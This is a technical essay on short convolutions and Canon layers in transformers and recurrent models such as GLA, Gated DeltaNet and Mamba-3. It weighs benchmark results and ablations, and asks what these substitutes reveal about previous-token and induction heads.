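A transformer with 8 billion parameters can have over a thousand attention heads, so it can spare a few to copy from the previous token. If local mixing only replaces those heads, its benefit should shrink as models grow. Allen-Zhu tested this in 64 training runs with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the models had Canon layers, the short convolutions with residual connections that fit at four points in a block. Each run used 1 or 2 trillion tokens, and a run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000.

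These runs also tested whether local mixing can make up for a simpler recurrent design. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) instead made the recurrence more elaborate and dropped the short convolution.

### Transformers with up to 8 billion parameters

Sixteen of the runs compare Llama, a standard transformer design, with LlamaCanon, which has Canon layers at all four points. Allen-Zhu trained both designs at the same two learning rates in each of four settings, on the same text in the same order. The table gives the better result from the two rates. The average covers 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU. Lower perplexity is better.

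| Parameters and tokens | Average: Llama | Average: LlamaCanon | MMLU: Llama | MMLU: LlamaCanon | WikiText perplexity: Llama | WikiText perplexity: LlamaCanon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 13.67 | 13.17 |
| 1.3B, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 13.30 | 12.86 |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 11.45 | 11.09 |
| 8B, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 9.60 | 9.19 |

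Canon layers raised the average by 0.8 to 1.5 points. LlamaCanon had a higher average than Llama in all eight pairs of runs with the same learning rate, and in every setting its worse run scored higher than Llama's better one.

The gain on the 13 tests is smallest at 8 billion parameters, but the improvement in perplexity does not shrink in the same way. After 1 trillion tokens, Canon layers lowered the loss on WikiText by 0.037 nats per word at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.032 at 3 billion and 0.044 at 8 billion.

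Allen-Zhu also measured how many fewer tokens LlamaCanon needed to reach Llama's final MMLU score. The reduction was about 28 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 32 per cent at 3 billion, and 25 or 37 per cent at 1.3 billion, depending on the length of training. The 8-billion figure is fairly stable. Smoothing the curve in different ways gives 26 to 28 per cent, and moving the target score by a point in either direction gives 27 to 34 per cent. The estimate for 1.3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens is less stable, ranging from 21 to 46 per cent when the target moves by a point.

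Another comparison makes Canon layers look more effective than they are. At 1.3 billion parameters, LlamaCanon did better after 1 trillion tokens than Llama did after 2 trillion. But the second trillion tokens raised Llama's MMLU score by only one point and didn't raise its average score, so Llama was little harder to beat at 2 trillion tokens than at 1 trillion.

The 8-billion-parameter LlamaCanon also scored 63.6 on ten of the tests, slightly more than the 63.2 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. The ordinary Llama in the same experiment scored 62.6, so Canon layers added about 1 point, and most of the result comes from the training text. All 64 runs used Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote. In Nvidia's own tests, models trained on it scored 7 points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web corpus.

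### Why smaller experiments missed the gain

Allen-Zhu had previously trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic research. In those runs, Canon layers did not clearly improve transformers with rotary position encoding (RoPE). At that scale, changing the random initialization or the order of the training data could shift accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent, enough to hide an improvement of about a point.

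The later runs had at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus. Allen-Zhu changed both together, so it is unclear which made the gain visible.

Large effects still showed up in the smaller runs. Canon layers clearly helped transformers with no position encoding (NoPE), bringing them level with RoPE models. They also raised gated linear attention (GLA) without a convolution to the level of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet (GDN), and removing Mamba-2's convolution lowered it to the level of GLA without Canon layers. In each case, without local mixing, the model had no simple way to find neighboring tokens. RoPE provides one, which may be why RoPE transformers gain less from local mixing and why small experiments can miss the gain.

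KV shifting, which mixes each key and value with the previous one, had also produced lower losses in models of up to 19 billion parameters. Two groups of researchers, testing different designs, therefore found effects in the same direction. However, the KV-shifting runs at 19 billion parameters used far fewer tokens and were not tuned separately for each design.

### Position encoding and random seeds

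LlamaCanon adds convolutions to Llama and also applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions instead of all of them. Allen-Zhu chose this combination because it had worked better than full RoPE or no RoPE in small models with Canon layers. None of the 16 runs changes only the convolutions or only the position encoding, so the gains can be attributed only to the two changes together.

The reduced RoPE probably matters most in long texts. In one test, the model reads five sentences that each give a person's birth year, scattered through unrelated text, and must then give one of the years. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text and 1.3 billion parameters, Llama scored 39.8 per cent and LlamaCanon 93.1 per cent. But the transformers had trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, and the birth years and the question can make the prompt longer than that. With 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, Llama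 scored at most 2.6 per cent at any size, while LlamaCanon scored 27 to 70 per cent. With 500 tokens, all the transformers scored at least 99.5 per cent. Much of the difference at 4,000 tokens may therefore come from handling texts slightly longer than those in training, which reduced RoPE is known to help with.

The recurrent models in this study have no explicit position encoding, so any gain they get from Canon layers can't come from reducing it. Canon layers raised the average score of an improved GLA model at all three sizes. Local mixing therefore helps at this scale without any change to RoPE, though this doesn't show how much of the transformers' gain comes from local mixing.

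Another limitation is that the runs weren't repeated with different seeds. Allen-Zhu kept the random seed fixed and used the computing time to try two or three learning rates per model. This guards against the common mistake of tuning a new design more carefully than the old one, but it doesn't measure how much scores vary between seeds. If each of the eight transformer pairs were an independent coin toss, LlamaCanon would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. The pairs aren't fully independent, because they share a seed and much of their data, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the direction of the result.

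The size of the gain is less certain, because MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points between neighboring checkpoints, more than the final 1.8-point difference at 8 billion parameters. The learning curves, in which LlamaCanon stays ahead for long stretches, are better evidence than the final scores.

Allen-Zhu both designed and tested Canon layers. The code and results are public, and other researchers can examine all 16 trained transformers, but they would have to retrain the 48 recurrent models to examine those.

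### Gated linear attention catches up with Gated DeltaNet

GLA and GDN both keep a matrix S as their state and differ mainly in how they update it. GLA's update is

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(a_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

GDN adds only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already holds for the key:

S_t = a_t S_{t−1} + b_t (v_t − a_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

Here a_t controls how much of the old contents survives and b_t how strongly the model writes. This correction is called the delta rule.

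The usual versions of these models differ in other ways too. With vectors of d numbers, GLA's recurrent layer normally has 4d² parameters per block and GDN's has 6d². GDN also stores 1.5 times as many numbers. Allen-Zhu gave both models the same parameter count, memory size and number of heads, and trained them on identical batches.

Both also received a smaller output gate, which scales each channel of the layer's output. A full-sized gate can take up a third of the recurrent layer's parameters. The smaller version multiplies two narrow matrices with an inner dimension of 16, which cuts the gates from about 1.07 billion parameters to 6.6 million in the largest model. The saved parameters went to the rest of the recurrent layer. Allen-Zhu calls the resulting models GLA5 and GDN2 and says they beat the originals in tests at 1 to 3 billion parameters, but doesn't report those tests.

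The comparison also included a modified Mamba-2. Mamba-2 normally has no MLPs, so Allen-Zhu replaced half of its recurrent layers with MLPs to match the other models.

All three models kept their usual short convolution inside the recurrent layer, so "Without Canon" in the next table means without *additional* local mixing. The versions with Canon have three more convolutions per block: one before the recurrent layer, one before the MLP and one inside the MLP.

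| Size and model | Average: without Canon | Average: with Canon | MMLU: without Canon | MMLU: with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, GLA5 | 56.9 | 59.7 | 44.8 | 50.6 |
| 1.3B, GDN2 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 |
| 1.3B, Mamba-2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| 3B, GLA5 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 53.7 | 56.9 |
| 3B, GDN2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| 3B, Mamba-2 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| 8B, GLA5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
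| 8B, GDN2 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| 8B, Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 |

Without Canon layers, GDN2's average was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GLA5's at every size. With them, the two averages were within 0.3 points of each other. Their training losses also became nearly identical, with small rises and falls occurring together.

The benefit to GLA5 shrinks with model size. On MMLU, Canon layers saved it 62 per cent of its training tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40 per cent at 3 billion and 24 per cent at 8 billion. The benefit to Transformers did not shrink in this way. One possible reason is that GLA5 already had a convolution in every block, while Llama had no built-in local mixing.

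### Is the extra machinery just local mixing?

Allen-Zhu infers that much of what the delta rule and Mamba-2's update add is actually local mixing. Canon layers would then add less to a recurrent layer that already passes information between neighboring tokens, which would explain why GDN2 gained only about half as much from them as GLA5 did. Results from Boesch and Wee's small recall models are consistent with this, since removing old values from the state helped much less once those models had a convolution.

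The evidence on GDN2 is incomplete, however. With Canon layers, GDN2 still led on MMLU by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion, about half its lead without them. The runs were not repeated with different seeds, so both these leads and the near-ties on the average could be due to chance.

Two components can also have overlapping benefits without doing the same thing. The formula for the delta rule makes this clearer. Suppose the matrix holds only the previous token's pair, b_{t−1} v_{t−1} k_{t−1}ᵀ. The value that GDN then writes under the current key is, apart from the factor b_t,

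v_t − a_t b_{t−1} (k_{t−1} · k_t) v_{t−1}

This is a mixture of neighboring values, with a negative weight on the previous one. So the delta rule can perform a kind of local mixing, particularly if neighboring keys are similar. The built-in convolution may make them more similar by mixing overlapping groups of tokens into them. But the rule treats a distant token with a similar key the same way, except that the distant token has decayed more. Induction also requires the model to store B under A, which means the key at B's position must contain A, and the delta rule doesn't change the keys.

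The delta rule is meant to replace outdated information, which a convolution can't do. In Koren and colleagues' experiments, a simplified one-layer Mamba with a convolution still couldn't find the latest value of a key that had several. Most of the 13 tests measure knowledge and common sense, so they may rarely measure this benefit.

Mamba-2 fits the inference less well. If its update supplied useful local mixing, it should have outscored GLA5 without Canon layers, as GDN2 did, but it did so only at 1.3 billion parameters. With Canon layers, it scored 0.6 to 1.6 points below GLA5, although equal local mixing should have made their scores equal. At 1.3 billion parameters, Canon layers lowered its MMLU score by 2.3 points, and the drop persisted throughout the second half of training. A small gain from Canon layers can therefore mean that a model uses them poorly rather than that it already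 has the local mixing they provide.

Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments suggest that Mamba-2 gets most of its local mixing from its convolution, because removing the convolution reduced its performance to that of GLA without a convolution. On this evidence, Mamba-2's more elaborate update adds little to GLA's, though not because the update mixes neighboring tokens.

The results therefore suggest only that, once a model has enough local mixing, the delta rule adds little on standard tests at these sizes. It may still matter on tasks that require a model to update what it has stored.

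### Local mixing doesn't replace attention

With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 had higher averages than LlamaCanon at every size. They were much worse at finding information in a text. In the birth-year test, accuracies at 8 billion parameters were as follows, in per cent:

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9 to 98.2 |
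| 2,000 | over 97 | at most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 with Canon layers | at most 50.2 |

Canon layers generally helped GLA5 and GDN2 on this test, but with 500 to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, even the weaker transformer of each size did better than every recurrent model, with or without Canon layers. With 5,000 or 6,000 tokens, more than the transformers had trained on, the best recurrent models beat ordinary Llama. The size of the recurrent state isn't the limit, because five names and years need very little storage. The recurrent models may have failed to store the right sentences among so much other text, or to retrieve them afterwards, and the accuracies don't show which.

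On a popular test that hides a "special magic number" in a long text, the same models all scored at least 99.4 per cent with 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu argues that such a strange sentence stands out, which gives a recurrent model a cue to store it, whereas a birth year in ordinary prose does not.

In small models trained on synthetic tasks, the most striking benefit of Canon layers was that transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long. This benefit also failed to appear after ordinary pretraining, when almost no model could follow even two links. The test text gives three people's birth years, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the model must give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time, and every model scored within 5 percentage points of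 that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers. These scored about 50 per cent with or without Canon layers, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the text included 500 unrelated tokens.

The synthetic tasks gave models many training examples that required multi-step retrieval, while web text may contain few. Canon layers may make this skill easier to learn, but models still need examples of it in their training data.

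### Mamba-3 drops the convolution

Let v_t = B_t x_t be the product of key-like vector and input that Mamba-2 adds to its state. The update is

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + Δ_t v_t

where α_t determines how much of the old state survives and Δ_t is a step size that the model computes from the current token. The formula comes from treating the text as samples of a continuous signal. Between two samples, the model has to estimate how much input has arrived, and Mamba-2 uses only the value at the end of the interval.

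Lahoti and colleagues replaced this with a trapezoidal rule, which averages the values at both ends:

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t v_{t−1} + λ_t Δ_t v_t

The weight λ_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. The formula reduces to Mamba-2's when λ_t = 1. Otherwise, each update contains a weighted sum of v_t and v_{t−1}, which is a convolution with kernel size 2.

#### A different kind of mixing

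When Δ, α and λ are constant, this convolution only makes the newest token count for less than it would in Mamba-2. Suppose that Δ is 1, α is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. In Mamba-2, a token enters the state with a weight of 1, which falls to 0.9 at the next token and 0.81 at the one after. In Mamba-3, it enters with a weight of 0.5. At the next token, that 0.5 decays to 0.45 and the trapezoidal rule adds another 0.45, for a total of 0.9. From then on, the token has the same weight in both models.

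In a trained model, λ and Δ vary from token to token, so the next token can influence how strongly its predecessor stays in the state. But v_{t−1} still combines a key and an input from the same position. An ordinary short convolution mixes keys across nearby positions, and inputs likewise, before the model multiplies the two, so the product can contain A's key together with B's input. The trapezoidal rule never produces this combination, so on its own it can't bind B to A in a single layer as Mamba's convolution does.

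Mamba-3 also adds a learned constant vector to B_t and another to C_t, the query-like vector that reads the state. If these constants are b and c, and we leave aside the rotations that Mamba-3 applies to both vectors, the match between positions t and i becomes

(C_t + c) · (B_i + b) = C_t · B_i + C_t · b + c · B_i + c · b

The last term doesn't depend on any token. Because the state decays, this term gives recent positions more weight than distant ones, much like a convolution with gradually falling weights. Lahoti and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the constants help. Such a layer could pass some information about A to B's position, where later layers can use it in their keys. That would be the two-step circuit of an ordinary transformer, which a deep model has enough layers to learn.

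#### What the ablations show

Lahoti and colleagues trained versions with 440 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Neither constants nor trapezoidal rule | 16.68 |
| Trapezoidal rule only | 16.49 |
| Constants only | 15.81 |
| Both (Mamba-3) | 15.72 |
| Both, plus a separate short convolution | 15.85 |

The full model did slightly worse with the separate convolution, so Mamba-3 leaves it out. The difference is only about 0.008 nats, and the table has one result per version, so it is safer to conclude that the convolution had become unnecessary than that it did harm.

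Alone, the constants lowered perplexity by 0.87, compared with 0.19 for the trapezoidal rule. The rule's built-in convolution therefore can't be the main reason Mamba-3 works without a separate one.

There is no version with the separate convolution but without the other two changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the constants comes from replacing local mixing and how much is a new benefit. Canon layers outside the recurrent layer might still help, since the test added only the usual convolution inside that layer.

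Larger models also worked without the convolution. With 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Mamba-3 averaged 56.4 per cent on standard tests, compared with 55.8 for GDN, 55.7 for Mamba-2 and 55.4 for a transformer. Allen-Zhu found differences of this size unreliable at this scale. But Mamba-3 also had lower perplexity than Mamba-2 at all four sizes tested.

An average perplexity can hide a loss of recall, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on it. On two tests that require extracting facts from documents, Mamba-3 did slightly worse than Mamba-2 and clearly worse than GDN:

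| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| GDN | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 |

On the question-answering tests SQuAD and Natural Questions, Mamba-3 scored slightly higher than both. The models differ in more than their convolutions, so we can't tell from these scores whether dropping the convolution hurt recall. Lahoti and colleagues did not report recall for the version of Mamba-3 with a convolution.

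### Convolutions in current large models

Marin and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling each have more than 60 times as many parameters as Allen-Zhu's largest models. Both mix keys and also apply short convolutions to the outputs of attention and the MLP.

Mixing outputs has a more lasting effect than mixing inputs. A convolution on the output of attention adds some of the previous token's result to the residual stream, where every later layer can use it, while a convolution on the input passes the mixture only to that attention layer.

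These models show that short convolutions are practical at this size, but not how much they improve the result. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size without them. The 8-billion-parameter runs are stronger evidence of a benefit because they include such a comparison.

Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, also often use short convolutions. Qwen3-Next alternates attention with GDN layers, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel. Standard GDN and Mamba-2 layers apply a convolution just after their input projections, so a hybrid that uses them unchanged has local mixing in its recurrent parts.

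In hybrid models, attention layers compensate for the weakness of recurrent layers at retrieval. Lahoti and colleagues built hybrids with five recurrent layers for every attention layer, and gave the attention no position encoding. On SWDE, the Mamba-3 hybrid scored 58.5 and the Mamba-2 hybrid 58.2, both well above the pure transformer's 48.9. On FDA, the Mamba-3 hybrid scored 65.9, below the Mamba-2 hybrid's 71.0. So a hybrid can also work without the separate convolution, though it may do worse on particular tasks.

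### What it costs to run

Allen-Zhu's first, simple implementation of Canon layers made training steps about 13 per cent slower. With the later, faster version, the time for each training step of a 4-billion-parameter transformer changed as follows:

| Canon layers | Change in step time |
|---|---|
| On the queries, keys and values | 0.8 to 2.0% faster |
| Inside the MLP | 0.7 to 0.9% slower |
| Before attention and before the MLP, together | 3.2 to 3.6% slower |
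| All four | 2.1 to 3.3% slower |

The convolution on the queries, keys and values adds some computation, but the new code still ran faster because it also combines two steps that the standard software performs separately.

With 28 per cent fewer tokens and training steps that take up to 3.3 per cent longer, a model would reach the same MMLU score in about a quarter less training time. The simple implementation would save about 18 per cent. These estimates combine a speed test with separate runs that measured the token saving, and the speed test used a different model and newer hardware. The estimates cover only training, because Allen-Zhu gives no text-generation speed for the faster version.

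Mamba-3 generates text slightly faster than Mamba-2. In the longest test, with 16,384 tokens, it took about 6 per cent less time to read and then generate text. Leaving out the convolution may explain part of the speedup, but Lahoti and colleagues also wrote new low-level code for Mamba-3 and used the existing code for Mamba-2.

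## What do the substitutes show about the job of previous-token heads?

Local mixing still improves transformers with 8 billion parameters, even though they have plenty of attention heads that could copy from the previous token. Either the learned heads do their job poorly, or local mixing does something more. To decide which, we need to know what that job is, and there are three plausible answers.

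On the binding reading, a previous-token head attaches a token A to the token B that follows it, so that an induction head can find B when A comes up again. On the local-context reading, the head serves many purposes, such as joining the pieces of a long word or telling "not good" from "good", and binding is only one of them. On the position reading, the head supplies information about order that the residual stream lacks. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) changes attention scores but adds nothing to the residual stream, so an MLP can't tell from it which token came just before. A head that always attends one step back copies information about the previous token into the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

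All three could be partly true of the same head, but they make different predictions about built-in mixing:

| Reading | Where built-in mixing should help | Where it should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | In the keys, up to the layers that perform induction | On tasks with nothing to look up in the text |
| Local context | In every part of a block and at every depth | On tasks where neighboring tokens don't matter |
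| Position | In models with weak or no position encoding | In models that already encode position well |

### Evidence for binding

The simplest way to test a substitute is to put it into a model that has already learned the head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in his replication of the work of Olsson and colleagues, using two-layer, attention-only transformers that often had exactly one previous-token head and one induction head. Removing the previous-token head raised the loss, and replacing its attention pattern with fixed attention to the previous token undid 99 per cent of that increase.

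This shows where the head has to attend, but not how the model uses the head's output. The replacement kept the head's value and output matrices, so the head still passed the same kind of information to every later part of the model. A head that only helped to complete common two-word phrases could also have passed the test.

The weights of the Redwood models are better evidence for binding. The previous-token head copied each token into a separate set of directions in the residual stream. The induction head's query and key matrices converted those directions back into ordinary token vectors and compared them with the current token. This path mostly determined where the induction head attended.

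Olsson and colleagues turned the same idea into a score. For each later head, they computed one matrix per earlier head, comparing the current token with what that earlier head has copied. They added up these matrices, giving more weight to earlier heads that attend mostly to the previous token, and took the sum of the eigenvalues. A large positive sum means the later head favors positions whose preceding token matches the current one. In small attention-only models, this score agreed well with the prefix-matching score.

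Their main ablations provide less evidence about binding. They ran the model once and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head forced to use its saved pattern. A previous-token head that only did binding would seem useless in this test, because the saved patterns already include its effect on later heads' attention. They also removed heads without fixing the patterns, and that test does measure this effect.

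The smeared-key experiment is a more direct causal test. It changed only the keys, and a one-layer model then went through the phase change, so extra context in the values or the MLP can't explain the result.

Even for induction, previous-token heads do more than mark the keys. The induction heads in the Redwood models also matched pairs of tokens, which requires information about the preceding token in the query as well as the key. In a model with only one previous-token head, that head probably contributed to both the keys and the queries, but smeared keys replace only its contribution to the keys.

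### Mixing helps where there is nothing to match

If binding were the whole job, local mixing should do little for a task that requires no lookup. Allen-Zhu tested such a task with arithmetic modulo 23. The model reads an expression with each operator before its operands, such as

+ × a b − c d

and must give the value of (a × b) + (c − d), without writing out any intermediate steps. It has to learn the tables for single operations during training. Nothing that followed an earlier copy of a number helps with the answer, so induction is useless here. Yet with Canon layers, a transformer did as well on expressions with up to 13 operations as an ordinary one did with up to 10.

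Local context is a simple possible explanation for the gain. A Canon layer covers four positions, so the vector at b can contain the multiplication sign, a and b. The MLP at that position could then look up the product without using attention. Allen-Zhu instead attributes the gain to faster learning that progresses from short expressions to longer ones, and the accuracies fit both explanations.

The contrast is clearer in Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which failed at arithmetic and at generating sentences from an artificial grammar when Allen-Zhu removed its built-in convolution. It could still follow chains of links and list an item's dependencies about as well as before. This is the opposite of what the binding reading predicts, because those two tasks are the ones that require lookups.

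GDN may still need binding despite this result. Its recurrent state also carries information between positions, so one layer could bind a key to its value and a later layer could look it up. Mamba did something similar when it solved a variable-distance recall task without its convolution. A one-layer GDN can't do this, and Boesch and Wee found that its recall suffered badly without a convolution. In a deeper model, something other than the convolution can apparently do the binding, while the convolution's other uses are harder to replace.

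#### One block is not enough

The residual stream keeps what each block adds, so information about the previous token added in the first block would remain available to induction heads at any depth. Olsson and colleagues also found most induction heads in the first half of their 24- and 40-layer models. So if the binding reading is right, mixing in the first block should bring most of the benefit, and mixing in the last blocks very little.

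But in Allen-Zhu's 12-layer transformers, Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of the gain. They fell furthest short on the hardest chain-following task, where questions had up to 16 links.

This rules out the narrowest form of binding, in which a head only labels each token with the previous token's identity. A broader form can still explain the result, because each lookup produces new information that later layers may have to bind to neighboring tokens again.

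#### Names longer than the window

The 16-link task also tests whether a short convolution helps when it can't cover a whole key. Each link consists of two names of five to seven tokens each. At the first token of the second name, a single convolution reaches only the last three tokens of the first name.

With a vocabulary of four, three tokens have 64 possible combinations. If the text contained 125 names that were random strings, about 86 per cent of them would share their last three tokens with another name. A single convolution therefore can't identify the preceding name. Ordinary RoPE transformers failed the task completely within the training budget, but those with Canon layers answered 16-link questions with high accuracy.

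Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers combine the tokens of a name into richer local vectors, which attention can then match over long distances. This is the local-context reading, in which induction is one of the things that benefit. The first block's four Canon layers together could carry a signal 12 positions, almost the length of a link, so lack of reach alone doesn't explain why that block wasn't enough.

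Two observations about other models also suggest that binding is not the only use. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model with KV shifting, only 17 of the 128 sets of keys and values ended up with the arrangement that induction needs. Researchers have also reported previous-token heads in many transformers, including BERT, in an analysis that Olsson and colleagues cite. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so predicting the next token can't be the only reason such heads form. But BERT could also use some form of binding, because finding an earlier copy of a phrase helps fill a gap in a later one.

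### What happens to position encoding

A transformer with no position encoding (NoPE) is the best test of the position reading. In its first layer, a head's attention scores depend only on the tokens' content. If the word "the" appears ten times, all ten copies get the same attention, even if one comes right before the current token, so this layer can't contain a reliable previous-token head. Later layers can recover some order information from the causal mask, which gives each position a different number of earlier tokens to attend to.

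On Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, NoPE transformers without Canon layers scored close to zero. With Canon layers, they matched RoPE transformers that also had Canon layers on most tasks and did slightly better at following chains. They were weaker only on the artificial grammar, where the model must work out nested structures in sequences of up to 1,000 tokens. This probably requires information about longer distances, which a convolution over four positions doesn't provide.

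#### Nearness is not enough

Two other methods give a NoPE model a sense of which tokens are near without mixing their vectors. ALiBi lowers the attention score between positions i and j by

|j − i| × 2^(−8h/H)

where H is the number of heads in the layer and h is the number of the head, counting from 1. Hard-ALiBi instead blocks all attention beyond a distance of h. Canon layers clearly outperformed both.

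One possible reason is that the formula's penalty always favors the current token over the previous one, so a head needs some other way to single out the previous token. With 12 heads, head 1 has the steepest penalty, 0.63 per step. If all tokens otherwise had the same score, this head would give about 47 per cent of its attention to the current token, 25 per cent to the previous one and 13 per cent to the one before that. Head 1 of Hard-ALiBi can attend only to the current and previous tokens, but with equal scores it would still divide its attention evenly between them. A Canon layer can pick out the previous token exactly.

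The comparison is imperfect because both methods also restrict attention. A head that can't attend beyond a few positions can't search the rest of the text, while Canon layers leave every head free to do so. Still, the result suggests that previous-token heads matter partly because they provide the content of the neighboring token, and not only because they indicate which tokens are near.

#### How much RoPE is left to do

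Allen-Zhu's tests suggest that Canon layers supply some, but not all, of the position information a model needs. Models with Canon layers did best with RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions, rather than on all or none of them. The main version applied RoPE to half of the dimensions in half of the heads. Applying it to every dimension in a quarter of the heads, or to a quarter of the dimensions in every head, gave fairly similar results.

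Allen-Zhu attributes this to Canon layers locating the nearest tokens, which leaves RoPE to handle only longer distances. The weaker results on the artificial grammar without RoPE fit this explanation.

Local mixing can replace some position information, and richer position information can also replace a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of induction heads that rely on position vectors instead of such a head.

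However, the recovery of NoPE models doesn't show that the purpose of previous-token heads is to supply position. Binding and local context both require access to neighboring tokens, which a NoPE model has trouble getting. Canon layers provide that access, so they should improve performance even if the heads' purpose is binding or providing local context. The results are better evidence for what a previous-token head needs to work than for what its output does.

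### What a successful replacement can hide

All these tests infer what a previous-token head does from what happens when a substitute replaces it. But a substitute can do several other jobs as well as the head's. If the model improves, some of the improvement may come from those other jobs, and that part is not evidence of what the original head does.

#### A wider channel

A previous-token head that attends only to position t − 1 adds W_O W_V x_{t−1} to the vector at position t. In a model with vectors of 768 numbers and heads of size 64, this term can carry at most 64 independent combinations of the previous token's numbers. A convolution on the same vectors adds w_1 ⊙ x_{t−1}, which can carry all 768 numbers if none of the weights is zero. Matching this would take at least 12 previous-token heads, the usual number of heads in a layer at this width.

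A previous-token head and a convolution can each do things the other can't. The head, for example, can write the information in new directions. Canon layers inside a gated MLP also mix 4,096 channels that attention heads never write to directly. When a model with these layers does better than an ordinary one, part of the gain may come from a kind of communication that the learned heads never provided.

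#### Easier training

A convolution also changes how a model learns, for example by passing gradients directly to earlier tokens. Knowledge storage is a good place to look for this effect because it doesn't require the model to search the text.

In Allen-Zhu's tests with invented biographies, transformers with gated MLPs stored about 30 per cent less than those with standard MLPs, and Canon layers recovered about half of the shortfall. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts can learn only a tenth as much as ordinary models in this setting, and Canon layers outside the experts recovered at least half of that shortfall too.

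Both designs learn facts slowly, and earlier work found that differences between architectures shrink when each biography appears 1,000 times in training instead of 100. The benefit therefore seems to be mostly faster learning. Better local context may partly explain this, since names and facts often span several tokens. These gains don't show that previous-token heads store knowledge.

#### A pattern that depends on the text

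Unlike a fixed convolution, a learned head can vary where it attends. For example, it might usually attend one step back but sometimes attend to the start of a word that spans several tokens.

Scherlis's result suggests that this flexibility helped very little in his models, but they had two layers and no MLPs. An average over all tokens can also hide a large effect on a few of them. Among trained substitutes, RWKV-6 reduced its loss by only about half a per cent by making its mixing weights depend on the input.

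### Do previous-token heads become rarer?

If local mixing does the job of previous-token heads, a model trained with it should be less likely to learn them. The previous token's information is available from the start, so a head that copies it again would reduce the loss much less. Counting previous-token heads in otherwise similar models with and without local mixing would test this directly.

Olsson and colleagues give a simple score for such a count. They run a model on ten ordinary texts and average the attention a head gives from each token to the previous one. A perfect previous-token head scores 1. The score doesn't show how consistent a head is. A head with a score of 0.8 could give 80 per cent of its attention to the previous token everywhere, or all of it at four positions out of five and none at the fifth. A fixed convolution could imitate the first pattern but not the second.

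In models with local mixing, the score can also miss heads that copy the previous token. Suppose a model shifts its values by one position, as many heads in the KV-shifting model mostly do. A head that attends to the *current* position then copies the previous token but scores zero, while a head that attends to the previous position copies the token two back and gets a perfect score. With Canon layers before attention, every position already contains a mixture of up to four tokens, so it is even harder to tell which token a head copies from where it attends. A low count could mean that the heads have disappeared or that they now do the same job with a different attention pattern.

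Researchers would therefore have to trace the information itself, for example by changing one token and checking which heads carry the change to the next position. Allen-Zhu's study of small Canon models leaves out interpretability, except for a short description of preliminary results on the chain-following task. The models tracked whether each name was at the start or the end of a link, and computed parts of the chain before the first question appeared. These results concern what the models represent and don't identify the heads responsible.

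Indirect evidence from other models is mixed on whether built-in substitutes remove the need for previous-token heads. In Based, the first layer's convolution did the work of a previous-token head in associative recall. The NanoGPT contest models already had smeared embeddings and shifted keys, but adding vectors for pairs of consecutive tokens cut several more seconds from their training time. Built-in mixing had evidently not given them all the local information they could use, so training might still favor heads that supply more of it.
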